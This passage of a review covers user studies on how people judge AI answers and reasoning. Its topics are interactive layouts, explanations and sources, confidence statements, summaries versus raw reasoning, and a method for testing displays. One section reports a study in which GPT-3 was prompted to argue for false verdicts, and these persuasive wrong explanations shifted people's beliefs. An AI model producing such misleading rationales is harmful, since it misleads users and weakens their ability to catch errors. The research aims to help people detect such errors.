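| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph linking the quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Someone who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90 percent on verdicts, better than the average for any layout. We therefore can't tell from the verdicts whether the new layouts made people more discerning or only more suspicious. Finding the wrong step is a better measure because a suspicious reader still has to choose among four to seven steps. People were significantly better at finding it with each of the three interactive layouts than with plain text. The differences in time between pairs of layouts were not significant.

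The paper gives exactly the same overall statistical test result for verdicts, wrong steps and time, which is almost certainly a copying error. The conclusions about accuracy are based on the comparisons between pairs of layouts, which have their own results.

Unlike the plain text, the interactive layouts put the problem beside the solution, listed the problem's main quantities and gave each quantity its own color. In the notebook sum, the list would include 36 blue and 59 red notebooks, so a reader could quickly spot a step that added 36 and 56. The study didn't test these features separately, so any of them could account for the improvement.

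These results are compatible with those of Lim and colleagues. The structured formats in that study changed what the model wrote, and a plan gives the reader more text to check. The layouts that Zhou and colleagues tested made it easier to compare each step with the original problem. That comparison is probably what people need help with, and a designer can support it without having the model write a plan.

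Some interfaces mark suspicious steps for the user. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents ReasonDiag, which highlights errors and uncertain steps and links them to the earlier steps they refer to, so users can see how an error spreads. The editable topic tree made by Pang and colleagues also helped people notice and interrupt reasoning that was going wrong. With automatic marks, people may stop checking the unmarked steps, so a test of such a tool should include errors that it fails to mark.

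### Explanations, sources and confident wording

People can check arithmetic against the problem, but they often ask a model about things they don't know. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population. Each person saw eight answers from a fictional model, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

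| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average for correct and wrong answers. Without any support, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with correct ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement and confidence whether the answer was correct or wrong, and made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

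Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the model is right. In this experiment, it raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If *p* is the share of correct answers, the explanation helps overall when

6.5*p* > 8.7(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.57

A model that is right 90 percent of the time would easily pass this threshold if people responded to it as they did to Theta. Its users would be right more often overall but would miss more of its remaining mistakes. That may be acceptable for trivia but not for drug doses.

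Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. Those who did were more likely to reject a wrong answer (37.0 percent accuracy compared with 24.2 percent), though people who click may be more careful anyway. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which users of other systems can't assume.

Contradictions within an explanation also helped people find errors. When Theta wrongly answered yes to the question about Brazil, its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts about half of the continent's people in Brazil. People agreed with 69.7 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the particular questions may account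 for some of the difference. Still, an interface that tidies up a model's reasoning may remove one of the few warnings a non-expert can recognize.

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that a sentence about the model's confidence affected people more than a flaw in its reasoning did.

Sixty-eight participants each judged six short factual answers. Half of the answers came with a flawed rationale, and some rationales ended with a statement such as "I am confident in my reasoning" or an admission of doubt. People accepted 94 percent of answers with a correct rationale and 86 percent of those with a flawed one. They accepted 96 percent when the rationale ended with a statement of confidence, 84 percent when it ended with an admission of doubt, and 91 percent when it ended with neither.

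These statements did not help distinguish correct rationales from flawed ones, because each appeared equally often with both. An interface should therefore show confidence only if someone has checked that it matches how often the model is right. Flawed rationales are harder to interpret because they can accompany correct answers. In the paper's example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, but its rationale places the city in California. Someone who rejected the answer because of this error would be wrong about Miami.

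Sun and colleagues also varied whether the rationale appeared immediately, after a delay or when the user pressed a button. This made no significant difference, but each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the researchers could have missed a moderate one. Several participants wanted a short summary first, with the full version available if they needed it.

People may also trust an explanation more than they should because it is long. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favored longer and more detailed explanations. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares people's confidence in models' answers with the models' confidence. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that the 2024 paper found people overestimate a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations.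 *Trust Me on This* (2026), a user study of answers based on retrieved documents, likewise found that people's trust did not always match the quality of the answer.

### Arguments for a false claim

An explanation can do more harm when it argues for something untrue. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this with 589 people in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). Participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation. The main results concern news headlines.

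GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing "This is true because" or "This is false because", and the researchers then selected ones that were relevant and coherent. A "deceptive" explanation is one where they had GPT-3 argue for the wrong verdict. The term doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive anyone.

A wrong verdict by itself raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation moved these beliefs a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the wrong direction. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They suggest false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler reason could be that people who already lean toward the truth have less room to move when an honest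 explanation agrees with them.

Explanations that did not logically support their verdict had less influence. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that contradictions put people off, and suggests that a display could help by making it easier to check whether the evidence supports the claim. Relying on users to judge their own expertise would be risky, because people who were confident in their knowledge were sometimes influenced more, according to MIT Media Lab's summary of the experiment, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025).

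### Summaries and raw reasoning text

The leading commercial products show summaries instead of raw reasoning text. These are quicker to read, but they may leave out the wrong step, contradiction or expression of doubt that would have warned the user.

Palod and colleagues compared raw reasoning text with summaries in an experiment with five groups of 25 people. The participants, who had finished high school, judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult entrance-exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The researchers chose questions that participants could follow but probably not solve. Each person saw four correct and four wrong answers.

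| What came with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Raw reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments for and against improve their judgment. People who saw the raw reasoning text accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, and they were as good at telling correct answers from wrong ones as people who saw arguments for and against. Accepted answers were also less likely to be wrong in all four groups that saw an explanation than in the group that saw none.

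Even these differences are uncertain. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so its standard error is roughly 5 points. The standard error for comparing two entries in the last column is about 10 points, so the 6-point gap between raw text and summaries is uninformative. Showing both sides is still worth testing further because the group that saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers.

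When people rated the raw reasoning text as helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. People seem to have called the text helpful when it convinced them, so a designer who relies on this rating could easily choose the most persuasive display.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries in this experiment, and the makers' own summaries may be better or worse. The experiment also measured how summaries affect people, not whether they preserve what matters. A more direct test of that would be to summarize raw texts that each contain a known wrong step, an expression of doubt or an admission that the model followed a cue, then count how often the summary keeps it. Anyone can run this test on an open model, but only the maker of a commercial model has both the raw text and the summary.

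### How to choose a display

A team can compare displays in a fairly small experiment if it decides beforehand what users have to judge.

1. Write down the judgment. A teacher may need to find the wrong step, while someone approving a payment only needs to decide whether to stop it.
2. Collect outputs that are known to be correct and make copies with one planted error each. Vary the type and position of the error. Add some of the model's own mistakes, because planted errors may be easier to spot.
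3. Keep the content the same in every display, unless the aim is to test a summary or a different kind of explanation. Assign displays at random, and show each person only one version of a problem.
4. For each output, record the verdict, the step chosen, the time taken and the person's confidence as a percentage. Ask which display people prefer only at the end.
5. Calculate detection (the share of faulty outputs that people flag), false alarms (the share of sound outputs that they flag) and how often they find the wrong step. Count people who missed the error altogether as not having found it.
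6. Compare average confidence with the share of correct verdicts, separately for sound and faulty outputs. If people are 85 percent confident on faulty outputs and right about 60 percent of them, they are overconfident by 25 points where it matters most.

The study needs enough sound outputs to measure false alarms. A team would need about 130 independent judgments of sound outputs for each display to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference like the one between 7.7 and 19.2 percent. Lim and colleagues had 26, and Zhou and colleagues showed each participant only one sound solution. If each person makes several judgments, the total must be somewhat larger.

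The best display also depends on how common errors are in actual use. Suppose people using display A detect 80 percent of errors and wrongly flag 8 percent of correct outputs, while people using display B detect 92 percent of errors and wrongly flag 20 percent of correct outputs. For 1,000 outputs, the results would be as follows.

| Faulty outputs | Missed with A | Missed with B | False alarms with A | False alarms with B |
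|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| 50 | 10 | 4 | 76 | 190 |

With 500 faulty outputs, B prevents 60 misses but adds 60 false alarms, so it is better whenever a miss does more harm than a false alarm. With 50 faulty outputs, it prevents 6 misses but adds 114 false alarms, so it is better only if a miss does more than 19 times as much harm. People may also become less watchful when errors are rare, so a team should repeat the test at a realistic error rate before choosing B. If two displays perform about equally well, it is reasonable to choose the one people prefer, since they are more likely to keep using it.
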